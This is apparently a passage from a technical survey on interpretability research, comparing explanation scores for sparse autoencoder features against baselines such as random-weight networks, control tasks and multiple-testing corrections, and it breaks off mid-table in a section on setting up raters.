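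An explanation that names only a meaning, such as "deadlines for payment", also applies to paraphrases of the original passages. If a paraphrase leaves the latent inactive, the explanation has produced a false alarm, which a test that uses only the original passages will miss. Some latents may track a particular wording. They are right to be inactive on the paraphrase, and the explanation should have mentioned the wording.

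## Do automated scores tell learned features from random ones?

Automated scores often fail to distinguish learned features from random ones. Explanations of latents from a language model with random weights can score about as well as explanations of a trained model's latents. But the scores fall to chance when the model receives pure noise, and some other measures clearly separate trained from untrained systems.

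### Language models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues made the comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which they released in 2025 and revised in 2026. They used Pythia, a public family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Difference from the trained model |
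|---|---|
| Trained | None |
| Re-randomised | Random numbers replace all the weights, with the same mean and variance as the originals |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | The same, but each token keeps its learned embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the input |
| Initial | The weights are those the model had before training |
| Noise control | The weights are unchanged, but each token gets a new random embedding every time it occurs |

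A re-randomised model represents "rent" with the same numbers every time, even if those numbers are meaningless. In the noise control, unlike in the other random versions, the numbers change at each occurrence, so nothing in the model's activations can depend on which word it is reading.

The researchers trained SAEs on each version at several layers and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and scored them, mainly by fuzzing. The researchers reported the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the scorer rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

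In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise control stayed close to 0.5. Detection scores and measures of how well the SAEs rebuilt the activations were also broadly similar for trained and random models. The pattern held when the researchers trained SAEs for two of the models on ten times as much text. A much smaller SAE rebuilt the activations clearly less well, but its explanations scored about the same.

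Random versions of the smallest models did score lower than the trained ones. One possible reason is that smaller models had smaller SAEs, since every SAE had 64 latents per dimension of the layer. The smallest Pythia model has 512 dimensions, so its SAEs had 32,768 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary. The largest has 4,096 dimensions, so its SAEs had 262,144 latents, enough for several per token.

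### What the random models' latents track

Many latents in the random models seem to track a single token. One latent in an initial model was active on "trainers", whether the passage was about tennis coaches, medical equipment or running shoes. Another, in a re-randomised model, was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. In a forum discussion of the paper, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that such latents account for the high scores. These latents are the easiest to explain, because "active on this word" describes them completely and a scorer can apply that description almost without error.

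The explainer sometimes missed even this. It described the "Stark" latent as representing nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something, much as other models made up rules for random numbers.

A little algebra shows how a random model can have such orderly latents. Suppose that an embedding x is a sum of a few directions from a large set,

x = Dz

where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list of numbers, nearly all zero, that says which directions are present. A layer with a random weight matrix W turns x into

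Wx = (WD)z

The list z is unchanged, so the same few items are present, each with a new direction given by a column of WD. An SAE can search for these directions just as it would have searched for the old ones. Real layers also contain steps that are not simple multiplications, but in Heap and colleagues' experiments with artificial data, a small random network seemed to preserve this kind of structure despite them. The network's outputs were also fairly sparse when its inputs were only noise, so random networks may add some sparsity as well. The researchers left open whether preserving sparsity or adding it matters more in Pythia.

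This supports a common reply to the paper, that the scores were right. If a latent in a random model is active on "papers", it does track "papers", and an explanation that names the word is correct. But a correct explanation doesn't show that the model learned the feature. Similarly, when people read the top sentences for random directions in BERT, the sentences usually did have something in common. An explanation can score well because of regularities in the text alone.

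### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected training to produce more abstract features, so they also measured how many different tokens each latent responded to. For each latent, they took its top-activating examples and calculated the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each token t. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0. One whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

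| Version | Entropy | Fuzzing score in the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Rises with depth | High, including for some latents that cover many tokens |
| Random weights | Usually lower, with no such rise | High on average, but lower for latents that cover more tokens |
| Noise control | High at every depth | Near guessing |

In the trained models, later layers contained more latents that were active on a variety of words, as one would expect if the model gradually combines words into broader concepts. The random models' latents were active on only one or a few tokens at every depth, but their explanations scored about as well on average as those for the trained models.

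High entropy alone does not show that a latent is abstract, because latents in the noise control were active on many tokens in no pattern that an explanation could capture. The informative latents have both high entropy and a high score. They respond to different words that share something describable, and Heap and colleagues found them only in the trained model. One, for example, was active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. The average score does not show this difference because it counts such a latent the same as a latent for the word "papers".

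Low entropy doesn't show that a latent is simple, either. The invented latent that is active on "by" before a point in time has an entropy of 0, but so does a latent that is active on every "by", and only the first requires the model to use context. A test to tell them apart would need passages in which "by" occurs but the first latent is inactive. Entropy can therefore reveal some learned features that average scores miss, but it will overlook others.

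### SAEs with random parts

A trained language model can also be paired with an SAE that is partly random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. An SAE has two main parts. Its encoder computes how active each latent is, written fᵢ(x) in the earlier formula, and its decoder holds the directions dᵢ that rebuild the activations. The researchers trained three restricted versions:

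| Baseline | What stays random | What can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The directions | The encoder |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The directions, within limits | The encoder, and the directions as long as each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point |
| Frozen encoder | The weights that determine what activates each latent | The activation thresholds and the directions |

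The cosine of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

To score the explanations, the researchers sampled 200 latents from each SAE. GPT-4o mini wrote an explanation of each latent based on up to 15 of its top-activating sequences. The researchers then ran a detection test with a separate copy of the model on 100 other sequences, 50 that activated the latent at varying strengths and 50 random ones that did not.

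The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen version 0.88. The researchers ran this comparison only once, so the small difference may be due to chance. Some of the baselines' best latents had descriptions that would look impressive in a paper, such as "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines".

The soft-frozen directions are not really random by the end of training, so this near-match doesn't show that random latents are as interpretable as learned ones. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given target. A soft-frozen direction can turn about 37 degrees before its cosine with its starting point falls to the limit of 0.8, and that is enough to raise its cosine with almost any target to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance that any of the SAE's 73,728 directions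 could match a particular target exactly is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵, but a direction can be useful without matching exactly.

The encoder matters even more, because it determines when a latent is active, and an explanation score depends only on that. The soft-frozen SAE's encoder was free to learn, so its latents could become active on sensible groups of inputs regardless of its directions. Only the frozen encoder uses fixed random weights to determine when latents are active, which is what the explanations describe.

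With a frozen random encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. The fully trained SAE's latents averaged 0.90, and since no score can exceed 1, at least two thirds of them must have scored above 0.7. A score above 0.7 was therefore between 2.2 and 3.3 times as common with a trained encoder as with a random one, so it is only weak evidence that the encoder has learned something.

The 30% is still far above chance, because a scorer that guessed would almost never get more than 70 out of 100 right. These latents respond to random directions in a trained model's activations, as in the experiment with human raters and BERT, and some of those directions are partly explainable.

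### Probing and editing

Korznikov and colleagues also compared the SAEs on tests that do not use explanations. Sparse probing selects the latents whose activity best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately those latents classify texts, where guessing would score 0.5.

In causal editing, the researchers change the model's activations and observe its output. For example, they replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". If the edit works, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged.

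The table gives averages over three training runs for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reconstructs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
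| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's summary, the baselines match fully trained SAEs in probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Both claims are fair, but no baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly at editing, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which did badly at probing.

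The editing score's scale is also misleading. An edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, the average of 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for preserving the others. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely better than that. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones, so Shi and colleagues treat layer 12 as the informative comparison.

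At that layer, the soft-frozen decoder did nearly as well on causal editing when the researchers tightened its limit so that directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with their starting points. Its causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, while explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69. An SAE evidently does not need well-learned directions to do well on this test.

Across all layers and models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 for causal editing. Three training runs are too few to detect a small difference, so the remaining comparisons do not show that the SAEs were equal. Some tests of how well SAEs can control a model's output show a clearer difference. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Makelov and others in which GPT-2 had to work out who receives something in a sentence. SAEs with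 frozen random decoders were markedly worse than trained ones at controlling its answer.

The baselines succeed in probing partly because they have so many latents. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, among tens of thousands, some will match a concept by chance.

### Artificial data with known features

Nobody has a list of Gemma's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features, and added together an average of about 20 of them to make each data point. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and the same average number active as in the data. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the feature's direction.

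When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them found three out of 3,200. The fourth type, the TopK SAE, which allows a fixed number of latents to be active on each input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four types still explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. An SAE can thus reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features.

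The artificial features were independent, whereas real ones such as rent and money tend to occur together. On a separate benchmark with related features, TopK again recovered features best. Its advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where frozen versions of TopK were competitive with the trained one. Heap and colleagues also used TopK SAEs, so using TopK does not avoid the problem with explanation scores.

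### Tests that separate trained from random models

According to Heap and colleagues, automated scores did distinguish trained from random models in Bricken and colleagues' study of a single-layer model. This is consistent with the larger gap in the smallest Pythia models.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison on a Pythia model with a billion parameters, using several scores from their benchmark. Explanation scores were only slightly higher for the trained model, but sparse probing scores were much higher. Part of that gap doesn't come from the SAEs, because a classifier that used the activations directly was right 94% of the time with the trained model and 84% with the random one. The 84% shows that even a random model's activations retain much of the information about a text.

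Two further scores in the benchmark test whether switching off selected latents removes one concept without disturbing others. The trained model did better on one, and the random model did better on the other. Neither result is strong evidence, because *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* later recommended against using either score. Shi and colleagues report that one of the two scores ranked a set of perfectly correct latents below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

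The difference was much larger in a study of models that predict the moves of chess games. Researchers know exactly which piece is on each square, so they can check whether latents contain this information. Shi and colleagues give the best results on two scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | How well single latents track facts about the board | How well latents reconstruct the whole board |
|---|---|---|
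| Trained | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Heap and colleagues argue that chess is very different from language. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and has its own meaning, so a latent that only tracks the word will look meaningful. An important chess idea, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or correspond to any one move in the text. That makes chess a better test of learning, since a model must compute the position from the list of moves.

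Even in chess, a careless test can give latents credit for trivial information. At the first layer of the trained model, latents reconstructed the board with a score of 0.52, although the layer contained little information about the position. Many pieces were still on their starting squares, so they were easy to guess. When the researchers excluded those squares, the score fell to 0.01.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which shares three authors with the Pythia comparison, looks at computation instead of individual latents. The Jacobian is a table of how strongly each latent after a step in the model responds to each latent before it. This table was always substantially sparser in trained models than in random ones, meaning that each later latent depended mainly on a few earlier ones. SAEs trained specifically to make the table sparse increased its sparsity more in trained models than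 in random ones, but their explanation scores were very similar to those of ordinary SAEs.

### Checking latents against human labels

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) introduces two scores that distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones in image networks. The method uses photographs that people had already labelled, including birds with labels such as "spotted breast". For each label, it finds up to three latents that together are active on the images with that label, and calculates F1. The matching score is the average F1 over all the labels.

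A latent might match "spotted breast" only because spotted birds tend to appear against certain backgrounds. To check for this, the researchers used an image generator to change one property of a picture while keeping everything else the same, for example by giving a plain bird spots. They removed failed edits by hand. If the matched latents really track the property, adding it should switch them on and removing it should switch them off. The second score is

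average change for the added property − average change for the removed property

Suppose that giving birds spots switches on the "spotted" latents in 60% of the pictures, and removing the plain pattern switches off the "plain" latents in 50%. The score is then 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1. Latents that do not respond to the edits score 0.

The researchers compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE with random weights and with completely random activations. The matching score was clearly lower in both random conditions, and the editing score fell nearly to zero. Three older measures did not separate the conditions reliably. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on one of these, which measures whether an SAE preserves the similarities between images.

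The matching score still has to be compared with a random baseline, because untrained SAEs scored higher as they got larger. More latents give more chances of a coincidental match, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the untrained score when comparing SAEs of different sizes. A high matching score also didn't always mean the match was real. As TopK SAEs trained on the bird images got larger, their matching score generally rose, but their editing score peaked early and then fell sharply.

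These scores avoid some weaknesses of automated explanations because people chose the concepts before anyone looked at the latents. However, they only test concepts that people have labelled, so they cannot be used to assess a latent that tracks something else. The image network was trained in every comparison between SAEs, so the study, unlike Heap and colleagues' work with Pythia, did not test whether scores can detect a random network.

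### What remains open about SAEs

Heap's and Korznikov's groups both present their results as criticism of the scores, not as evidence that SAEs fail. A test that gives similar results for good and bad SAEs cannot show that a particular SAE is bad. The abstract latents that appeared only in trained Pythia models are evidence that SAEs can find something a model has learned.

How much they find is less clear. An average explanation score does not show how many latents track single words rather than broader concepts. Even a latent that clearly depends on training may be a mixture of the features the model uses, as most latents were in the artificial data. An accurate explanation of such a latent would predict when it is active, but could still give the wrong idea of how the model works.

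## What should an explanation score be compared with?

Researchers should compare an explanation score with the score that the same procedure would give if their claim were false, so the right baseline depends on the claim. A score well above chance can show that an explanation predicts when a latent is active. To show that the network learned the latent, the score also has to be higher than the scores for latents from an untrained network.

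### Testing a method where the answer is no

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They tested 8,064 voxels (small cubes of the image) for a change in signal while the photographs were showing. Sixteen voxels passed a significance threshold of 0.001, which was common at the time, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. About eight should pass by chance alone, and false positives tend to clump because neighbouring voxels have similar signals. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at a threshold of 0.25.

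In the journal version, they reported that 26% of the relevant 2008 papers in *NeuroImage* had used no such correction. The study won an Ig Nobel prize, and a blogger wrote in Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* that it had changed how researchers think about these corrections.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested methods for producing saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a neural network's classification. The researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting from the top layer, and checked whether the maps changed. The maps from gradients and GradCAM did change. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps however many layers were random, so their maps could not be explaining what the network had learned.

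This was hard to discover by looking at the maps. An edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using any network, produced very similar pictures. With another method, integrated gradients, a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the positive and negative values in the map no longer matched the original ones. The bird remained visible because the method multiplies its result by the image.

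*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses a similar problem with probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. A probe that identifies parts of speech might be reading them from the activations, or it might have memorised which words are usually nouns. For a control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

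On activations from the language model ELMo, a simple linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe got 97.3% and 92.8% right, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Without the control task, the two probes would have looked equally good.

### Which baseline tests which claim

Each baseline for feature explanations removes something different and keeps the rest of the procedure the same:

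| Baseline | What researchers do | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random input sets | Show the rater passages that no feature selected | The rater reports a pattern only when there is one |
| Swapped explanations | Score each feature with another feature's explanation | The score depends on what the explanation says |
| Shuffled activations | Reassign a feature's activations among the passages at random, then explain and score it again | The explanation captures a link between the text and the feature's activity |
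| Random directions | Explain random vectors in the same layer | The feature is easier to explain than an arbitrary direction |
| Untrained SAE | Explain latents from an SAE with random weights | Training the SAE made its latents easier to explain |
| Random weights | Train an SAE on a network that has learned nothing | The score depends on what the network learned |
| Noise embeddings | Give each token new random numbers whenever it occurs | The score depends on which words the network is reading |

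Random input sets, swapped explanations and shuffled activations can expose a credulous rater or a faulty test, but they can't show whether a feature came from a trained network or a random one. For example, a latent in a random network that activates on the word "papers" would pass all three checks if its explanation named that word.

A baseline that swaps explanations between latents is stricter when the latents are active on similar text, because it shows whether the explanations contain the details that distinguish them. If one latent is for Hebrew and the other is for computer code, almost any scorer will notice the mismatch.

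Researchers can also check whether a scorer can do well without the explanation. Chen did this with stored fuzzing tests from the public site Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 latents. The code that built the tests had put an average of 3.6 marks on each inactive passage and 1.9 on each active one. A rule that used only the number of marks achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the explanations. Chen had built the number of marks on the inactive passages into this rule, but a rule without that information still reached 0.905.

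The language models may not have used this shortcut. When Chen gave active and inactive passages the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, while Llama 3.1 70B's score hardly changed. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best rule that ignores explanations and loses that advantage when the explanations are swapped.

A control has to test for the specific shortcut that researchers suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would let the model recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only an activation's position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from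 the same position. All 50 probes in the main results did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

### Beating one baseline and failing another

The same result can look strong or empty depending on the baseline:

| Result | Baseline it beat | Baseline it did not clearly beat |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists of top examples for BERT's neurons | Random sentences (14%) | Random directions (82%) |
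| Latents from the largest Pythia model had high fuzzing scores | Noise embeddings | Random weights |
| Language models scored 0.838 on GPT-2's fuzzing tests | Coin flips (0.50) | Counting the marks (0.969) |
| A linear probe on ELMo's second layer identified 96.6% of parts of speech | The control task (65.2%) | An untrained network (96.3%) |

A result can be informative even when it fails to beat a baseline. Hewitt and Liang found that a part-of-speech probe was nearly as accurate on an untrained network as on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 31.4 points on ELMo's second layer and only 20.6 on the untrained network. The probe could identify individual words more easily in the untrained network, and probably relied on them more. To do as well on ELMo's second layer, it must have used something else in the activations, so the similar accuracy doesn't show that the layer learned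 almost nothing about parts of speech.

### Correcting a score for its baseline

If S is the explanation score, S₀ is the baseline score and 1 is a perfect score, then

corrected score = (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

This is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the explanation achieved. The fully trained SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment had an average score of 0.90 on a test where a coin flip would score 0.50, which gives

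(0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

But their SAE with a soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88. Against that baseline, the corrected score is

(0.90 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88) ≈ 0.17

The formula equals 1 − (1 − S)/(1 − S₀), the proportion of the baseline's errors that the explanation avoids. The trained SAE's explanations led to errors on 10% of passages, 80% fewer than a coin flip's 50% but only 17% fewer than the baseline's 12%. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses the same formula to compare a probe's errors with its errors on a control task.

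Corrected scores are unstable when the baseline is close to 1. The abstract of Korznikov and colleagues' paper gives the baseline as 0.87 instead of 0.88, which alone would raise the corrected score from 0.17 to 0.23. Negative values are also hard to interpret. The language models that did worse than counting marks would have a corrected score of about −4.2, although they were right most of the time. It is therefore better to report S and S₀ alongside the corrected score.

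Subtracting the baseline, as Hewitt and Liang did, can give a different impression from the corrected score. Their linear probe beat its control task by 26.0 points and their flexible probe by 4.5, which made the linear probe nearly six times as selective. The corrected scores, 0.90 and 0.63, are much closer because the flexible probe could have beaten its control task by at most 7.2 points.

### When a harsher baseline is unfair

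A baseline is unfair if it removes something the claim allows. The soft-frozen SAE, which is only partly random, is a reasonable baseline for the claim that letting the directions move freely makes latents easier to explain. For the weaker claim that people can use the explanations to predict the latents' activity, the relevant comparison is 0.50, provided the test has no shortcuts.

Similarly, a network with random weights still transforms its input. Adebayo and colleagues point out that untrained image networks can help remove noise from pictures because their architecture suits images. An explanation that scores no better than one from a random network may therefore still be correct, like the one for the "papers" latent.

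The choice of test material can also make a baseline unfair. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object in the trained networks, and its maps looked different from those for a random network, so it passed this version of the test after failing the original. It may have failed the original partly because a picture with one main object leaves little else to highlight. But its maps for those pictures changed little when the network's weights were random, and that remains a good reason not to trust a map just because it looks sensible.

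Some baselines have information that the scorer lacked. OpenAI's published simulation data list each neuron's five top-activating passages first. Chen found that predicting activity throughout those five passages and nowhere else gave an average correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. GPT-4 had not seen this order, but the result still shows that a scorer could outscore GPT-4 just by recognising the top-activating passages, without knowing which words in them activate the neuron.

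Control tasks have a similar weakness, because they assume that only the probe can learn the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses prompts to extract information from a language model, and it learned 74% of the random tags in a control task. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The researchers concluded that the assumption needed re-examining.

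### Testing one feature

An average score cannot show which individual features stand out from the baseline. Suppose that a latent's explanation scores 0.93. A researcher can run the same procedure on 1,000 baseline features, such as latents from a network with random weights, and count how many score at least as high. If 12 of them do, the p-value is

p = (1 + 12) / (1 + 1,000) ≈ 0.013

This p-value is roughly the chance that a feature no different from the baseline features would rank so high. The chance that the latent is random is a different quantity, because it also depends on how many real features there are. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the latent as one of the features, which keeps the p-value above zero. The baseline features should also be active about as often as the latent, since rarity can affect scores.

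### Testing 10,000 features

If a researcher tests 10,000 features at the 5% level and none of them differs from the baseline, about 500 (10,000 × 0.05) will pass by chance. The salmon study produced false positives this way, and Cronbach had warned Rorschach researchers about the problem 60 years earlier. The problem remains when some features are real. If 1,000 of the 10,000 are real and the test detects 80% of them, the results will include about 800 real features and 450 false ones, so about 36% of the reported features will be false.

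The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it misses many real effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported results. To keep this rate at 5%, the researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the kth with 0.05 × k/m, and finds the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold. The feature with that p-value passes, as does every feature with a smaller one.

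Here is an example with ten features:

| Rank k | p-value | Threshold 0.05 × k/10 | At or below the threshold? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.025 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.030 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.120 | 0.035 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.310 | 0.040 | no | no |
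| 9 | 0.580 | 0.045 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.840 | 0.050 | no | no |

Without any correction, six features would pass. Four pass under Benjamini-Hochberg and two under Bonferroni. The third feature passes under Benjamini-Hochberg, even though its p-value is above its own threshold, because the fourth feature's p-value is below its threshold.

The procedure assumes that the tests are independent or positively related. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which describes a tool for analysing genetic sequences, also offers a stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli that works however the tests are related. This version divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. The sum is about 2.9 for ten features, so only the first feature in the table would pass. For 10,000 features it is about 9.8.

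Testing many features also requires many baseline features. As *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) points out, a p-value based on ranking cannot be smaller than 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of baseline results. With 1,000 baseline features, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. The Bonferroni threshold for 10,000 features is 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005, so a feature can pass only if there are at least 199,999 baseline features. Benjamini-Hochberg can work with 1,000, but it will accept either none of the 10,000 features or at least 200, because its threshold for accepting k features, 0.05 × k/10,000, does not reach the smallest possible p-value, 1/1,001, until k is 200.

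Researchers who search thousands of features and present only the best one should compare it with the best of an equal number of baseline features. Among 10,000 baseline features, about ten would reach the one-in-a-thousand level by chance. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) makes a similar comparison between the largest difference that any feature shows between two sets of text and the largest differences in shuffled data.

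### Dead salmons in neural networks

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, revised 2026), Méloux and colleagues use "dead salmon" to mean an explanation that an analysis produces for a system with no relevant mechanism to explain. They gave 300 film-review sentences to a BERT network with random weights and looked for activity related to whether each review was positive. Without correcting for multiple tests, they found significant correlations in several places. They also trained a simple probe that predicted the sentiment better than chance.

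They distinguish four ways in which an interpretability result can fail. The examples here apply them to feature explanations:

| Failure | Example | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Another sample of passages would produce a different explanation | More data, measures of uncertainty and corrections for multiple tests |
| Misspecification | No short phrase predicts the latent well | A different kind of explanation |
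| Non-identifiability | Two incompatible explanations fit equally well | Tests on which the explanations disagree |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A researcher cites a high fuzzing score as proof that the network uses a feature | A baseline that lacks whatever the claim is about |

The proposed test repeats the whole analysis on networks with the same architecture but random weights, then ranks the trained network's result among theirs. The p-value formula is the same as for a single feature, but each baseline result comes from a separate random network. Twenty random networks are enough to reach a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048. Researchers can also randomise only one block of layers or use a partly trained network, depending on the claim they are testing.

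Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks each time. In the first experiment, probes on every layer of trained BERT detected sentiment much better than chance, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, especially since its advantage over them grew in the later layers. In the second, probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in BERT's middle layers. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already in the token embeddings and remains after they pass through random layers.

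The third experiment tested whether a small Pythia model represents geography. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the model's activations on their names. The embeddings accounted for about 45% of the variation in location before any layer had processed them. When the researchers kept the embeddings but randomised the layers, this fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's later layers did significantly better than the randomised ones, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what was in the embeddings. Comparing the trained model only with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much its layers contributed.

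### When several explanations fit

A random baseline cannot help a researcher choose between two explanations that beat it by the same margin. Méloux and colleagues regard this as the deepest of the four problems and illustrate it with a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is 1.

An explanation of this network names the units that matter. The usual test is to set all the other units to 0 and check whether the output stays the same. Naming only A, only B, or both passes the test perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation does not narrow these to one, because A alone and B alone are equally simple and the two units have the same role in the network.

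Forcing a unit to a particular value can distinguish the explanations. When X is 0 and the researcher forces either unit to 1, the real network outputs 1:

| Units in the explanation | Fits normal behaviour? | Predicted output if A is forced to 1 | Predicted output if B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | yes | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| Only B | yes | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
| A and B | yes | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation that includes both units still fits. More tests can rule out explanations that used to fit perfectly, but they can't make a rejected explanation fit again. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which tests will distinguish between the candidates. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the explanations that still fit instead of picking one. They cite exhaustive studies of small networks, including their own *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), that found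 many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour.

Explanations of latents can have the same problem. "Deadlines for payment" and "the word *by* before a point in time" both fit the three contract passages at the start, and both would easily outscore explanations taken from other latents. The sentence about finishing a painting by noon fits only the second. If two properties always occur together in the available text, no sample of that text can show which one the latent tracks.

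### Objections to the statistical view

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat interpretability claims as statistical and causal inferences. One of the five alternative views they answer is that the failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. They reply that many of the fixes so far, such as simpler probes and random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. This is true, but the two views are closer than the reply suggests, since a better experiment solved the problem of units A and B.

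Realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, so only one explanation can be right. Méloux and colleagues do not dispute this, but they say a realist still needs evidence that rules out the alternatives. They also say that preferring simpler explanations can rule out some candidates, but many incompatible ones may remain, as with units A and B.

Bordt and colleagues argued in 2025 that explanations are summary statistics of what a network computes and need no causal theory. Méloux and colleagues accept this for claims about what a network does on ordinary inputs. A summary statistic is not enough to support a claim that a component performs a particular step, because that claim implies a prediction about what would happen if somebody changed the component.

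Judging an explanation by its usefulness, as pragmatists would, also requires a baseline. If a researcher steers a model with a latent labelled "politeness" and the model becomes more polite, this supports the label only if steering with random directions of the same strength increases politeness less.

The researchers expect every paper to report its baselines, its uncertainty and the scope of its claims, but not to use their mathematical notation. They exempt exploratory work, which produces hypotheses for later testing, and studies of how well people understand an explanation, which do not aim to measure its fidelity to the network.

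## How should human and machine raters be set to work?

Raters should predict what a feature does on new inputs, following rules that the researchers set in advance. They should not know whether the feature is learned or random, because even a good baseline is of little use if raters can guess which items belong to it.

The table lists the steps in order. Steps marked "Argument" make sense, but researchers do not seem to have measured their effect on feature ratings.

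| Step | Error it prevents | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the questions, exclusions and analysis before looking | Choosing the analysis that gives the best result | Argument |
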